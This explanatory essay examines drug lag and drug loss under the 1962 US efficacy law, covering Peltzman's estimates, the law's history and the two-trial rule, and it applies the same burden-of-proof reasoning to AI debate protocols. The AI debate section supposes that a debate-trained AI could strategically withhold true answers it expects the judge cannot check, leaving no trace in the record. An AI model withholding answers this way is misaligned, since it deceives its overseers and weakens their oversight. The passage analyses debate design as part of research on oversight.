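# Drug lag and the cost of demanding proof: what the 1962 drug law suggests about AI debate

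## What can go wrong when a claim must be proved before it is accepted?

Before a company may sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that licenses medicines, that the drug is safe and that it works. Congress added the second requirement in 1962. Since the early 1970s, economists and doctors have argued over how many good treatments that requirement has delayed or prevented. They call this delay drug lag, meaning how much later a drug reaches patients in one country than in another, or later than it would have without the requirement. The same problem arises wherever a claim must be proved before anyone acts on it, and a proposed rule for debates between AI systems would work in much the same way.

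A burden-of-proof rule treats a claim as unaccepted until the party making it has met a stated standard of evidence. For a drug, that party is the sponsor, the company applying to sell it. A federal appeals court's opinion in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, reproduced by OpenJurist, puts the burden of showing safety and effectiveness on the sponsor. The opinion lists failure to submit "substantial evidence" that the drug has its claimed effect as one ground for refusal. A refusal on that ground means only that the agency found the sponsor had not shown that the drug works, so the drug may still be effective.

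People who want the FDA to take further safety measures also carry a burden. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* examines such requests from ordinary citizens. The agency denied most of them, usually because it disagreed with the petitioner's scientific reasoning, and the study likens these denials to a failure to carry the "burden of persuasion". When the evidence is thin, the side that carries the burden loses, so doubt keeps a new drug off the market and also leaves existing arrangements in place.

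### Two errors, one of which takes three forms

A false acceptance means accepting a false claim, such as by approving a drug that does not work or does net harm. A false rejection means rejecting a true claim, such as by refusing a good drug and so keeping it from patients. Much of the literature uses the statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error" instead. *Drug Evaluations* follows the usual convention, calling the approval of an unsafe or ineffective drug a type I error and the refusal of a good one a type II error. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, reverse the labels. The labels depend on the starting hypothesis, so the plain names are less likely to cause confusion.

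The simplest kind of false rejection is an outright refusal, in which the agency turns down a good drug and the sponsor gives up.

Delay harms patients even when a drug is eventually approved. Those who fall ill during the trials and review go without it, and some cannot wait. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), Seidman quotes an American Medical Association spokesman who thought it "entirely possible" that long trials of a valuable drug could lead to more deaths than exact knowledge of its side effects would prevent. Slow review is only one source of delay. *Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products* (Mochizuki and Maeda, 2026) describes how discussion of Japan's drug lag came to separate development delay, where companies apply later than they did elsewhere, from review delay, where the regulator takes longer to decide. An agency could halve its review time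 without reducing development delay.

A proof requirement can also keep claims from being made at all. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, which began much of the American argument, pointed out that the 1962 law could reduce the flow of new drugs in two ways. The FDA could reject drugs it judged ineffective, or the cost of supplying the required information could deter companies. A company deterred by the cost never applies, so the FDA has nothing to reject. Rare diseases are the clearest case, because a handful of patients may never buy enough of a drug to repay the cost of testing it. Congress accepted this reasoning in the Orphan Drug Act, finding "reason to believe" that companies would leave some promising drugs undeveloped unless the law lowered their costs and gave them incentives (FDA, *Orphan Drug Act Relevant Excerpts*).

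Drug loss occurs when no company develops or markets a good drug because proof costs too much. Japanese researchers use the term more loosely, for any drug approved overseas that no company develops for Japan. Mochizuki and Maeda found that, as of March 2023, American and European regulators had both approved 86 products that no company had begun to develop for Japan. All but 14 came from young biotechnology companies or were drugs for rare diseases or for children. The cost of proof only partly explains these cases, since Japan's drug prices are uncertain and its share of the world market fell from about 25% in 1998 to 4.4% in 2023.

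Drug loss also distorts the measurement of lag, because a drug that never arrives has no arrival date and is left out of the average. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology*, a study of children's cancer drugs in Japan and the United States, reports that the median lag among drugs that won Japanese approval may have shortened to 21.1 months after 2017, which would look like an improvement on its own, but that drugs without any Japanese approval became a growing problem.

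### A thousand claims

How common is false rejection? There are two natural ways to put a number on it, and they give different answers. Suppose that 1,000 claims come before a reviewer and that 600 of them are true. The reviewer applies a burden-of-proof rule and accepts 300 true claims and 20 false ones. (These are made-up figures.)

| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 300 | 20 | 320 |
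| Refused | 300 | 380 | 680 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The reviewer has refused 300 of the 600 true claims, a false rejection rate of 50%. Those 300 are also 44% of the 680 claims the reviewer has refused in all, so 44% of the refusals were mistakes. Both percentages count the same 300 claims, and they happen to be close here, so "the rule gets it wrong about half the time" could mean either.

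When the mix of claims changes, the true share of the refusals can change even if the false rejection rate does not. Suppose the reviewer still refuses half of the true claims and accepts 5% of the false ones, but only 100 of the 1,000 claims are true. The reviewer now accepts 50 true claims and 45 false ones, and refuses 50 true claims and 855 false ones. The false rejection rate is still 50%, but the true share of the refusals has dropped to 50 out of 905, or 5.5%. An auditor who found so few mistakes among the refusals might conclude that the rule was nearly harmless to true claims, even though it blocked half of them.

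In general, write *p* for the share of claims that are true, *m* for the false rejection rate and *a* for the share of false claims that the reviewer accepts. The true share of the refusals is then

*pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)],

which for the table is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38), or 44%. Nobody can get from one percentage to the other without knowing *p*, and *p* is usually the hardest of these quantities to find out.

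Someone deciding whether to believe a particular refused claim needs the share of refused claims that are true, which is 44%. The share of true claims that are refused, 50%, measures how often a debate rule would reject true claims. To judge whether the 1962 requirement screened out bad drugs more than good ones, we compare that 50% with the share of false claims refused, which is 95% (380 out of 400). If the two shares were equal, the reviewer would be doing no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Choosing how strict a standard should be requires both error rates, the share of claims that are true, and a judgment about how much harm each kind of mistake does. A list of good drugs that British patients had and American patients lacked identifies some of the 300 true claims that were refused, but it isn't enough to calculate either the 44% or the 50%.

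The table omits claims that were never brought, so it understates how many true claims the rule keeps out. If the burden of proving them deterred the owners of another 200 true claims, the rule has kept out 500 of 800 true claims, or 62.5%. An auditor who checked only the refusals would still report 44%.

### Whose losses show

In 1973 Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings on the charge that the 1962 law was keeping good drugs from patients. When Peltzman testified, Nelson challenged him to "name one, just one significant drug entity" that Britain had and the United States lacked. As Seidman recounts it, Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but declined to argue pharmacology, which was outside his field. He also explained that his estimate rested as much on drugs that companies had never developed as on drugs sold abroad. Nelson told him he had no case. Nelson's challenge was a reasonable test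 for drug lag, but it couldn't reveal drug loss, because no one can name a drug that was never developed.

Congress's supervision of the agency showed the same imbalance. FDA Commissioner Schmidt, whom Seidman also quotes, said that hearings criticizing an approval had been so frequent over ten years that the agency had not tried to count them, but that it could not find one hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug. Patients harmed by an approved drug can testify, but those who would have lived if a drug had arrived two years sooner usually never know it, and neither do their families. In *Deadly Overcaution*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, asks of each announcement that a life-saving drug has won approval, "how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act?"

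Some evidence suggests that officials respond to this. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, repeats a story from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying that such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is one anecdote, and Miller later made a career of criticizing the FDA. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser heard something similar when they ran a training program for FDA officials. When asked why they would not act on their best estimate of an uncertain risk, most of the officials said they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the sedative that caused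 severe birth defects in Europe.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also report an experiment in which 91 state court judges chose which of two equally effective drugs a company should sell. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but scientists disagreed, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Of the judges, 57% chose the old drug, although it would kill more people on the best estimate. They mostly said they feared liability if a patient died from the uncertain drug. If the company sold only the old drug, no one would learn how many lives the new one might have saved.

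AIDS patients were the main exception. They knew which drugs they were waiting for, knew each other, and were organized. On October 11, 1988, they and their supporters held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs.

The contrast between visible and invisible victims is less sharp than the FDA's critics suggest. When the agency refuses a drug, the company that paid for it knows what it has lost and can lobby. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, told the Senate that industry pressure on the FDA was a thousand times greater than pressure from consumer groups. Some false acceptances also leave victims whom no one can name. A patient who takes a useless drug, the kind the 1962 requirement was meant to catch, dies of the disease, and no one can point to the treatment that would have worked. The critics add in their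 essay that the market tends to correct a bad approval, since injuries bring complaints and lawsuits. Sometimes it does, and 16 of the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999 later left the market. Yet Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who themselves criticize overcaution, complain that the diabetes drug Avandia stayed on sale in the United States despite considerable evidence linking it to heart attacks.

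### The same rule for AI systems

AI debate is a supervision method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to assess directly. The two systems take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large piece of software and the other attacks it. They narrow their disagreement until the judge only has to check which version of a library is installed. In an experiment with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised accuracy from 41.3%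 to 57.6%, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not improve it significantly. As its title indicates, judges that were weaker AI models did not benefit in the same way.

The refusal rule adds a condition to such debates, which is that a claim earns no credit if the judge cannot check the argument for it. It is meant to stop a system from winning with a long argument whose flaw nobody can find. Milder versions already exist. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters are warned of deductions for unsupported claims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol rejects some correct arguments because it cannot distinguish them from false ones with the same structure. They call a protocol complete if an honest debater with a true claim can win, so a false rejection is a failure of completeness. They call it sound if a dishonest debater with a false claim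 can be beaten, so a false acceptance is a failure of soundness. There is reason to expect many false rejections. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano judged from their debates between people that experts can be justifiably confident of far more than they can prove, step by step, to a layperson in a reasonable time.

Drug approval has run under the 1962 law for sixty years, far longer than anyone has run AI debate. In both cases the party that must supply the proof has a stake in the verdict, since the company wants to sell its drug and the AI system is rewarded for winning. People have also tried to measure both kinds of error in drug approval, counting withdrawals to find bad drugs that were approved and looking for missing or late treatments to find good ones that were held back. Drugs that companies never submit for approval probably have a counterpart in debate too. An AI system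 trained under the refusal rule would have little reason to offer a true answer that it expected the judge to be unable to check, and the record of the debates would not show the answer it withheld.

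## What did American law require of drug makers before and after 1962?

From 1938, American law required drug makers to prove that new drugs were safe. In 1962, Congress also began to require proof of efficacy, meaning that a drug has the effect its maker claims. The thalidomide scandal got the 1962 law through Congress, but the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law.

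### When the government carried the burden

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a medicine without first showing that it was safe or useful. Prescription drugs had to match the composition listed in standard reference works, and the law banned false or misleading statements. Officials had to find and prove violations after the product was on sale.

That was hardest when the false statement was about what a medicine could do. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), describe how a Kansas City medicine seller named Johnson argued that the ban did not cover therapeutic claims. The Supreme Court agreed in 1911. Congress responded a year later by banning therapeutic claims that were both false and fraudulent, but in 1922 the government lost a case against a liniment advertised as a cure for tuberculosis. The court held that a maker who believed in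 the product had no intent to defraud, so officials had to prove that a seller meant to deceive as well as that the claim was false.

FDA staff later assembled an exhibit of products that were all legal under the 1906 law, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history. They included Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes, and Radithor, a tonic containing radium that slowly killed its users. A reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". A bill to replace the 1906 law was introduced in 1933, but Congress had still not passed it four years later.

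In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had used safely in tablets and powder against streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required anyone to. The mixture killed 105 patients, by the count in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, and many of them were children with sore throats.

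The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the rest, and with help from local officials and doctors they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could legally seize it only because Massengill had named it "Elixir Sulfanilamide". An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so the label was false. Ballentine notes that if the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

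### Proof of safety and approval by silence

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. The application had to include full reports of the tests done to show whether the drug was safe, along with its composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. Officials could refuse it if the tests were inadequate, or if the results "do not show that such drug is safe". The law therefore already put the burden of proving safety on the company, and officials could refuse an application without proving the drug dangerous.

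The FDA still had to act in time to keep a drug off the market. An application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials refused it or postponed the date, and they could postpone it only to the 180th day. After that, the government again carried the burden of proof, because officials could suspend a drug on safety grounds only if they found that new evidence showed it to be unsafe.

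Medicines already on the market in 1938 were exempt as long as their labels kept the same claims about their use. Drugs that companies supplied to qualified experts solely for investigation were also exempt. Seidman writes that for practical purposes neither the FDA nor anyone else supervised these investigations, even when the subjects were human.

Before 1962, Congress did not require evidence that a drug worked, but the FDA found that it could not judge safety without considering efficacy. George Larrick, FDA commissioner when the 1962 law passed, explained why to a House committee in 1964, in testimony that Seidman quotes. Had the agency used the dictionary definition of safety, Larrick said, it would have taken nitroglycerin, sulfanilamide and insulin off the market. All three can do serious harm, but doctors accept the risk because the drugs help patients. With lifesaving drugs, the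 agency therefore had to consider "whether a drug was effective in considering safety".

Calling a drug safe means judging that its benefits justify its risks, which requires some idea of the benefits. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukemia. A useless drug has no benefits to justify even mild side effects. The FDA describes the 1962 law as a recognition that no drug is "truly safe unless it is also effective".

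Larrick was talking about lifesaving drugs, however. Before 1962 the agency could not require evidence of effectiveness in an application, so a harmless remedy for a minor complaint could pass review even if it did not work. The efficacy requirement probably made the most difference to such remedies, since the FDA was already giving some weight to benefits when it reviewed drugs for deadly diseases.

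### Prices, claims and thalidomide

The American Medical Association (AMA) had done some of this checking itself since 1905, when it set up a council to examine medicines. The council's Seal of Acceptance program came to set standards for toxicity, efficacy and truthful claims. A drug had to meet them before its maker could advertise it in the association's journals. Wardell and Lasagna judge the council "strikingly successful", but the AMA dropped the seal in 1955. Senator Estes Kefauver charged that it had done so to sell more advertising. Advertising income did rise afterward, but it had been rising before, and the program had become much more work to run.

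Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee began hearings in 1959 on the drug industry's high prices, exaggerated advertising and poor evidence for many of its drugs. King's *The Drug Hang Up, America's Fifty-Year Folly*, a polemical history of drug policy, reports that Kefauver also targeted the FDA, where the head of the antibiotics division turned out to have taken nearly $300,000 from drug companies for articles and reports. The FDA, in *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998), attributes the efficacy requirement to concern about misleading and unsupported claims "coupled with high drug prices". The 1962 law included that requirement but not Kefauver's proposed price controls.

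Wardell and Lasagna, who were critics of the 1962 law, thought Congress would almost certainly have passed nothing without thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had blocked the application to sell thalidomide in the United States because the company had not adequately tested the drug's safety, which had been a ground for refusal since 1938. Ballentine credits the new-drug section of the 1938 law, which Congress had added because of the sulfanilamide deaths, with sparing the country a far larger disaster.

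Thalidomide reached American patients anyway, as an experimental drug. According to Seidman, the manufacturer's side distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, and about 20,000 patients received them, including 624 women reported as pregnant. Women who took these tablets in the first three months of pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies. Their doctors had no legal duty to tell them the drug was experimental.

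Wardell and Lasagna argue that the 1962 requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. That is a fair criticism of the efficacy requirement, since a sedative can work and still damage a fetus. It is less persuasive as a criticism of the whole law, because Congress also tightened the rules on experimental drugs, and thalidomide had reached those 20,000 patients as an experimental drug.

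### What changed in 1962

President Kennedy signed the *Drug Amendments of 1962* on October 10, 1962. The law authorized the FDA to require reports of animal and other preclinical tests, adequate to justify giving the drug to people, before human trials began. The agency could also require each investigator to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug on to other doctors. Investigators had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless the investigator thought this was not feasible or not in the patient's interests.

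The FDA used these powers to require a company to file a notice, known as an IND, before testing a drug in people. The notice describes the tests already done and gives a detailed plan for the rest. Wardell and Lasagna accepted that this had largely ended the practice of giving people new drugs after skimpy animal testing. They even thought the thirty days the FDA asked for was too short, and that a realistic review of a completely new drug might take two to three months.

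After the trials, the company applies to sell the drug. Since 1962 the FDA has had to refuse if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label. Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. The results must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has the claimed effect. A clinical investigation is a study in patients, and a controlled one compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who get something else, often a placebo. The definition does not require a new drug to work better than existing ones.

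Much of the evidence in earlier applications had consisted of doctors' testimonials that their patients had improved. Patients often improve without treatment, or because they expect to, and testimonials cannot rule this out. Wardell and Lasagna give the example of chaulmoogra oil, which doctors considered reasonably effective against leprosy for many years, until controlled trials showed that it did little more than a placebo. But they also defend uncontrolled studies, pointing to penicillin's dramatic effect on pneumonia. Experienced doctors could have good reason to think a drug worked, and be right, without the kind of evidence that Congress now required.

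The FDA did not publish its interpretation of "adequate and well-controlled" until September 1969, and it revised that interpretation in May 1970 after detailed criticism. In practice, reviewers have had to tolerate some flaws. A statistical consultant to the agency told Seidman that none of the trials the consultant examined would pass if the FDA applied the highest standards.

The 1962 law also required companies to keep meeting the burden of proof after approval. Under the 1938 law, officials needed evidence that a drug was unsafe before they could suspend it on safety grounds. From 1962 they could withdraw approval if new information, taken together with the old, left safety or efficacy unproved. Congress extended the efficacy requirement to drugs approved since 1938. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the makers of those drugs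 had two years to produce substantial evidence of efficacy, and the FDA then began a long review.

Congress also ended the pre-1962 rule that let a drug go on sale if officials did nothing. The FDA now had 180 days from filing, or longer if the company agreed, to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing. If the FDA missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it. The approval requirement applied to every application, including those for drugs whose efficacy nobody doubted.

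Some of the delay had little to do with science. Wardell and Lasagna found that applications from the drug company Pfizer sat for two to twelve months between the end of the technical reviews and the administrative review. They thought part of the reason was that, until 1972, the FDA's statisticians did not look at the evidence before the administrative review. By the early 1980s, an average review took two and a half years, about five times the period Congress had set.

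### How "investigations" came to mean two trials

Congress did not specify how many trials a company needed, but the FDA took the position that it had generally intended at least two, each convincing on its own. The agency's 1998 guidance bases this partly on the law's use of the plural "investigations" and on a 1962 Senate report suggesting that the wording described the amount, or "quantum", of evidence as well as its quality. The guidance also cites two later rulings, the FDA's own 1979 decision on the cough medicine Benylin and a 1986 appeals court case, *Warner-Lambert v. Heckler*. The plural noun and the line in the committee report are fairly weak support for a rule that can require a second large trial.

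The scientific case for requiring two trials is stronger. A single trial may have an unnoticed bias, or its result may depend on something peculiar to one hospital. Occasionally the data are fraudulent. A useless drug can also look effective by chance, which happens in one out of forty trials of such drugs at the usual level of statistical significance. Companies run hundreds of trials a year, so some of these false results will reach the FDA. If two independent trials are required, the chance that a useless drug will pass both falls to one in 1,600.

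Requiring two successful trials also makes it harder for effective drugs to pass. If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, an effective drug will fail 20% of the time when it needs one success from one trial, and 36% of the time when it needs two successes from two trials. A company can improve its chances by enrolling more patients or running extra trials, but this costs more and may take longer.

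Wardell and Lasagna, who disliked the 1962 law, did not find two trials excessive. They thought three or four well-run trials with similar results should be enough to show that a drug works, and remarked that the FDA was satisfied with two.

The FDA also made exceptions. It sometimes accepted one trial of a new use when studies of other doses, patient groups or stages of the disease supported the result. It could rely on a single large trial at several hospitals if the trial showed an important benefit, such as longer survival, and repeating it would have been ethically difficult. Congress confirmed in 1997 that one trial plus confirmatory evidence could be enough. The FDA's 2026 draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* explains how companies can use that option.

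### From 27 pages to 72,000

Seidman reproduces a set of figures from the drug company Parke-Davis that show how much paperwork its applications involved.

| Year | Product | Pages submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Epinephrine preparation | 27 |
| 1948 | Expectorant | 73 |
| 1958 | Another new drug | 430 |
| 1962 | Norlestrin, a contraceptive | 12,370 |
| 1968 | Ketamine, an anesthetic | about 72,000 |

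The ketamine application filled 167 volumes. The 1962 law does not explain all of this growth, because the page count had already grown sixteenfold by 1958, when companies had to prove only safety. The largest proportional jump came with Norlestrin. Parke-Davis applied in 1962, so it must have done most of the testing before Kennedy signed the law that October. The products also differ, and a contraceptive that healthy women may take for years raises more safety questions than a new preparation of epinephrine.

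The nearly sixfold increase between 1962 and 1968 is better evidence of the new law's effect, although it still compares two very different drugs. Peltzman said these costs could deter companies. But applications were growing quickly before the efficacy requirement existed, so a fall in the number of new drugs after 1962 would not by itself show that the requirement caused it.

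## How did Sam Peltzman estimate the cost of the 1962 law, and does the estimate stand?

Sam Peltzman, then an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded in 1973 that American patients had lost far more from the good drugs the efficacy requirement kept from them than they had saved by not buying useless ones. He compared the net loss to a 5% to 10% tax on their prescription spending. He reached that figure by forecasting how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, then using the sales of new drugs to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to buyers. The forecast is more reliable than the valuation, which depends on doctors finding out within about four years whether a drug works.

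### How many drugs went missing

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single active compound that no company had marketed before. These include almost all the important advances and cost about three times as much to develop as a new combination of existing drugs. Most of the "other new drugs" in his figures are such combinations, and the rest are existing compounds sold under new brand names.

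| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

The average number of new chemical entities fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. The timing alone does not prove that the law caused the fall, so Peltzman had to estimate what companies would have done under the old rules.

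He assumed that companies want a range of drugs suited to the size of the market they expect. They judge that market from the recent number of prescriptions and recent spending on doctors' services. Each year they close part of the gap between the number of drugs they want to have available and the number they have already developed. A growing market widens the gap, and every new drug narrows it. Because a drug took about two years to develop before 1962, Peltzman used three-year averages centered two years back. Fitted to the years 1948–62, his equation was roughly

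new drugs this year = −2,990 + 471 × log(prescriptions) + 46 × log(spending on doctors) − 0.67 × (new drugs introduced since 1945).

The last coefficient means that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The equation accounted for 80% of the variation in annual introductions.

Peltzman then put the actual market figures for the years after 1962 into the equation. It predicted an average of 41 new chemical entities a year, almost exactly the rate before the law. Companies introduced an average of 25 fewer a year than predicted, a shortfall of about 200 drugs by 1970. Those 200 would have included good drugs that the law kept out and bad drugs that Congress wanted to keep out, and the forecast doesn't show how many there were of each.

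Fifteen years of data is little to base an eight-year forecast on, especially since those years contained only two big cycles in new drugs. The forecast is also sensitive to the size of the market. With Peltzman's coefficients, a 1% rise in prescriptions adds nearly five drugs to that year's prediction, and prescriptions must grow by 5% to 6% a year to keep predicted introductions at 40. Even so, ordinary error in the coefficients probably can't explain such a large shortfall. Peltzman calculated that the average shortfall was more than ten times its standard error, the amount by which chance would typically move it.

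A bigger risk is that something outside the equation changed. It has no term for the state of pharmacology, so if postwar researchers had already found the easier drugs, it would still have predicted 40 new drugs a year. Peltzman found that research was already getting more expensive before 1960, with inflation-adjusted spending per new drug rising by 14.8% a year. But in 1965–69 that spending averaged about twice what the trend implied, and he attributed the excess to the law.

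He also looked at 42 classes of drugs in 1960–62 and related the number of new drugs in each class to the size and growth of its sales. Projected forward, that relationship implied slightly more new drugs in 1963–70 than in 1960–62, but the actual number was only 43% as high. The relationship explained just 14% of the differences between classes, and it also leaves out the state of the science. His brief comparison with Britain, where introductions fell much less, helps more here, because British companies could draw on the same discoveries.

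Critics attacked these findings before the article came out. The economist Milton Friedman had publicized them in a *Newsweek* column that, according to Reason's *Trends* (1973), even suggested abolishing the FDA. Senator Nelson's hearings followed. The published record, the Subcommittee on Monopoly's *Competitive problems in drug industry* (1973), dates them from February 5 to March 14, 1973. Seidman writes that the subcommittee's staff explicitly saw the hearings as a chance to refute critics of the law.

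The FDA told the senators that the decline had begun before 1962. Introductions had indeed dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation reproduces this slump from the market figures alone, but he had fitted it to those same years, so the match is weak evidence. The average after 1962 was well below even the bottom of the slump, which is stronger evidence that the law had an effect. But the slump also shows that introductions could fall by more than half in about three years without any efficacy requirement. The law probably caused much of the later fall, but Peltzman's conclusion that it caused all of it goes further than his evidence.

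### Did the important drugs keep coming?

The FDA also argued that Peltzman should have counted only "truly important, significant, and unique" drugs, which it said companies had been producing at a fairly stable rate for 22 years. If so, the law had removed only minor products and patients had lost little. Peltzman later replied that the FDA's criteria were highly subjective and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a statistically significant change.

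Sales can also be used to test whether the law removed only trivial drugs. If it had, the new drugs that remained should each have sold more on average than new drugs had before. Peltzman found that the average new chemical entity took about 0.1% of all prescriptions both before and after the law. Together, the new drugs of a typical year took 1.58% of prescriptions before the law and 0.57% after it.

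These figures leave out diuretics and oral contraceptives. Companies had essentially invented both classes just before 1960, so there were no older drugs in them to compare with the new ones. When Peltzman included them, the share fell only from 1.77% to 1.18%, a drop of a third instead of nearly two-thirds. He regarded these drugs as a late product of research done before the law, and noted that the share was down to 0.36% in 1967–70. His reading is reasonable, but the apparent loss in the first few years depends heavily on which drugs one counts. Sales are also a poor measure of a drug's importance when the disease is rare, because the drug may save the lives of its few users but barely affect national prescription figures.

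Dr. Henry Simmons, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, went further and told Nelson that he knew of no significant foreign drug, "known to be safe and effective", that Americans could not get and for which they had no good alternative. Seidman remarks that this comes close to a tautology. The FDA regarded a drug as known to be effective only if the evidence would justify approving it, so a good drug wrongly kept out by the agency's standard of proof could not count as missing. In September 1974 Simmons's successor, Richard Crout, told another Senate hearing that "we would modify that statement today". He said that some of the drugs sold only abroad offered potential gains in effectiveness, safety and convenience.

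### Turning missing drugs into dollars

Because nobody can observe the sales of drugs that companies never introduced, Peltzman compared sales of the new drugs of 1960–62 with sales of those introduced in 1964–69. The later drugs took a smaller share of prescriptions in their classes, although they cost about as much relative to older drugs as the earlier ones had. Demand for new drugs had therefore fallen. Perhaps the law had stopped exaggerated claims, so that doctors now judged new drugs more accurately, or perhaps it had deprived doctors of worthwhile drugs and of worthwhile information about them.

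Peltzman compared these possibilities using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a product and what they did pay. On a graph with a drug's price on the vertical axis and the number of prescriptions on the horizontal axis, demand is a line that slopes down to the right, because some prescriptions are worth more to buyers than others. The price is a horizontal line, and the surplus is the triangle above it and below the demand line. Peltzman drew two demand lines, a higher one for buyers who believe the manufacturer's claims and a lower one for buyers who have learned that the drug is worse than they thought.

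Some invented figures show what the two lines imply. Suppose that a prescription costs $4 and that buyers, relying on the advertising, purchase 100 of them. They think the first is worth $12 and each later one slightly less, down to $4 for the hundredth. They believe their surplus is ½ × $8 × 100, or $400. Suppose that every prescription is really worth $2 less than they thought. If they had known, they would have bought only 75 and had a surplus of ½ × $6 × 75, or $225. The other 25 prescriptions cost more than they are worth, which wastes ½ × $2 × 25, or $25.

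If the buyers were fooled, a law that gives them accurate information saves them $25 a year for as long as it would have taken them to find out for themselves. But if they were right about the drug, and the law pushes demand down to the lower line, they lose $400 − $225, or $175, every year. The same fall in demand could be a small gain or a much larger loss. To decide which, Peltzman looked at what happened to the older drugs as doctors gained experience with them. If doctors had been too optimistic, demand for those drugs should have dropped.

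Peltzman first needed to know how steeply demand sloped, because the surplus depends on it. He took 58 observations of drug classes with important new chemical entities, 31 from before the law and 27 from after it, and compared the new drugs' share of prescriptions with their relative price. The data were rough. Buyers seemed fairly insensitive to price when he estimated sales from price, but ten times as sensitive when he estimated price from sales. He thought the lower sensitivity was closer to the truth but used the midpoint of the two slopes to avoid overstating the loss.

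With that slope, the new drugs of a typical year gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million after it, a loss of $42.0 million a year. The surplus fell by 81%, although the new drugs' share of prescriptions fell by only 56%, because the area of the triangle is proportional to the square of the share. Peltzman assumed that a drug's benefits last indefinitely and discounted future benefits at 10% a year, so the present value of the loss (its worth today) was $420 million. Each year under the law added another loss of $420 million, because another year's worth of drugs was missing.

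The loss depends heavily on which of Peltzman's two estimates of the slope is used. The same formula gives about $2.6 billion with the lower price sensitivity and about $230 million with the higher one, a ratio of about eleven to one. Either way there is a loss, as long as buyers were right about what they were buying. The calculation also attributes the whole fall in demand to the law. If companies would have found fewer good drugs in the 1960s anyway, part of the $420 million has nothing to do with the efficacy requirement.

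As a cross-check, Peltzman also used research costs to estimate the loss. He treated the extra cost of developing a drug after 1962 as a price increase and estimated how many drugs it had deterred. He arrived at a loss of $523 million a year, but he again assumed that the law had caused all of the extra cost.

### Had buyers been fooled?

Demand for the drugs introduced before the law barely fell. The new chemical entities of 1960–62 made up 8.3% of prescriptions in their classes both one year and four years after introduction, while their average price fell from 1.41 to 1.33 times that of older drugs. For the drugs introduced in 1964–66, after the law, the share fell from 4.9% to 3.8% and the relative price rose from 1.18 to 1.22. All of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

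Peltzman still credited the law with preventing some waste. Demand for the pre-law drugs had fallen slightly more than demand for the later ones, and he assumed the whole difference came from buyers discovering that they had been misled. He put the first year's waste at $0.4 million, compared with a true surplus of about $43 million. He then subtracted the waste and projected the remaining surplus into later years.

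| Surplus in $ millions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Present value, if benefits last forever | Present value, if benefits last 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
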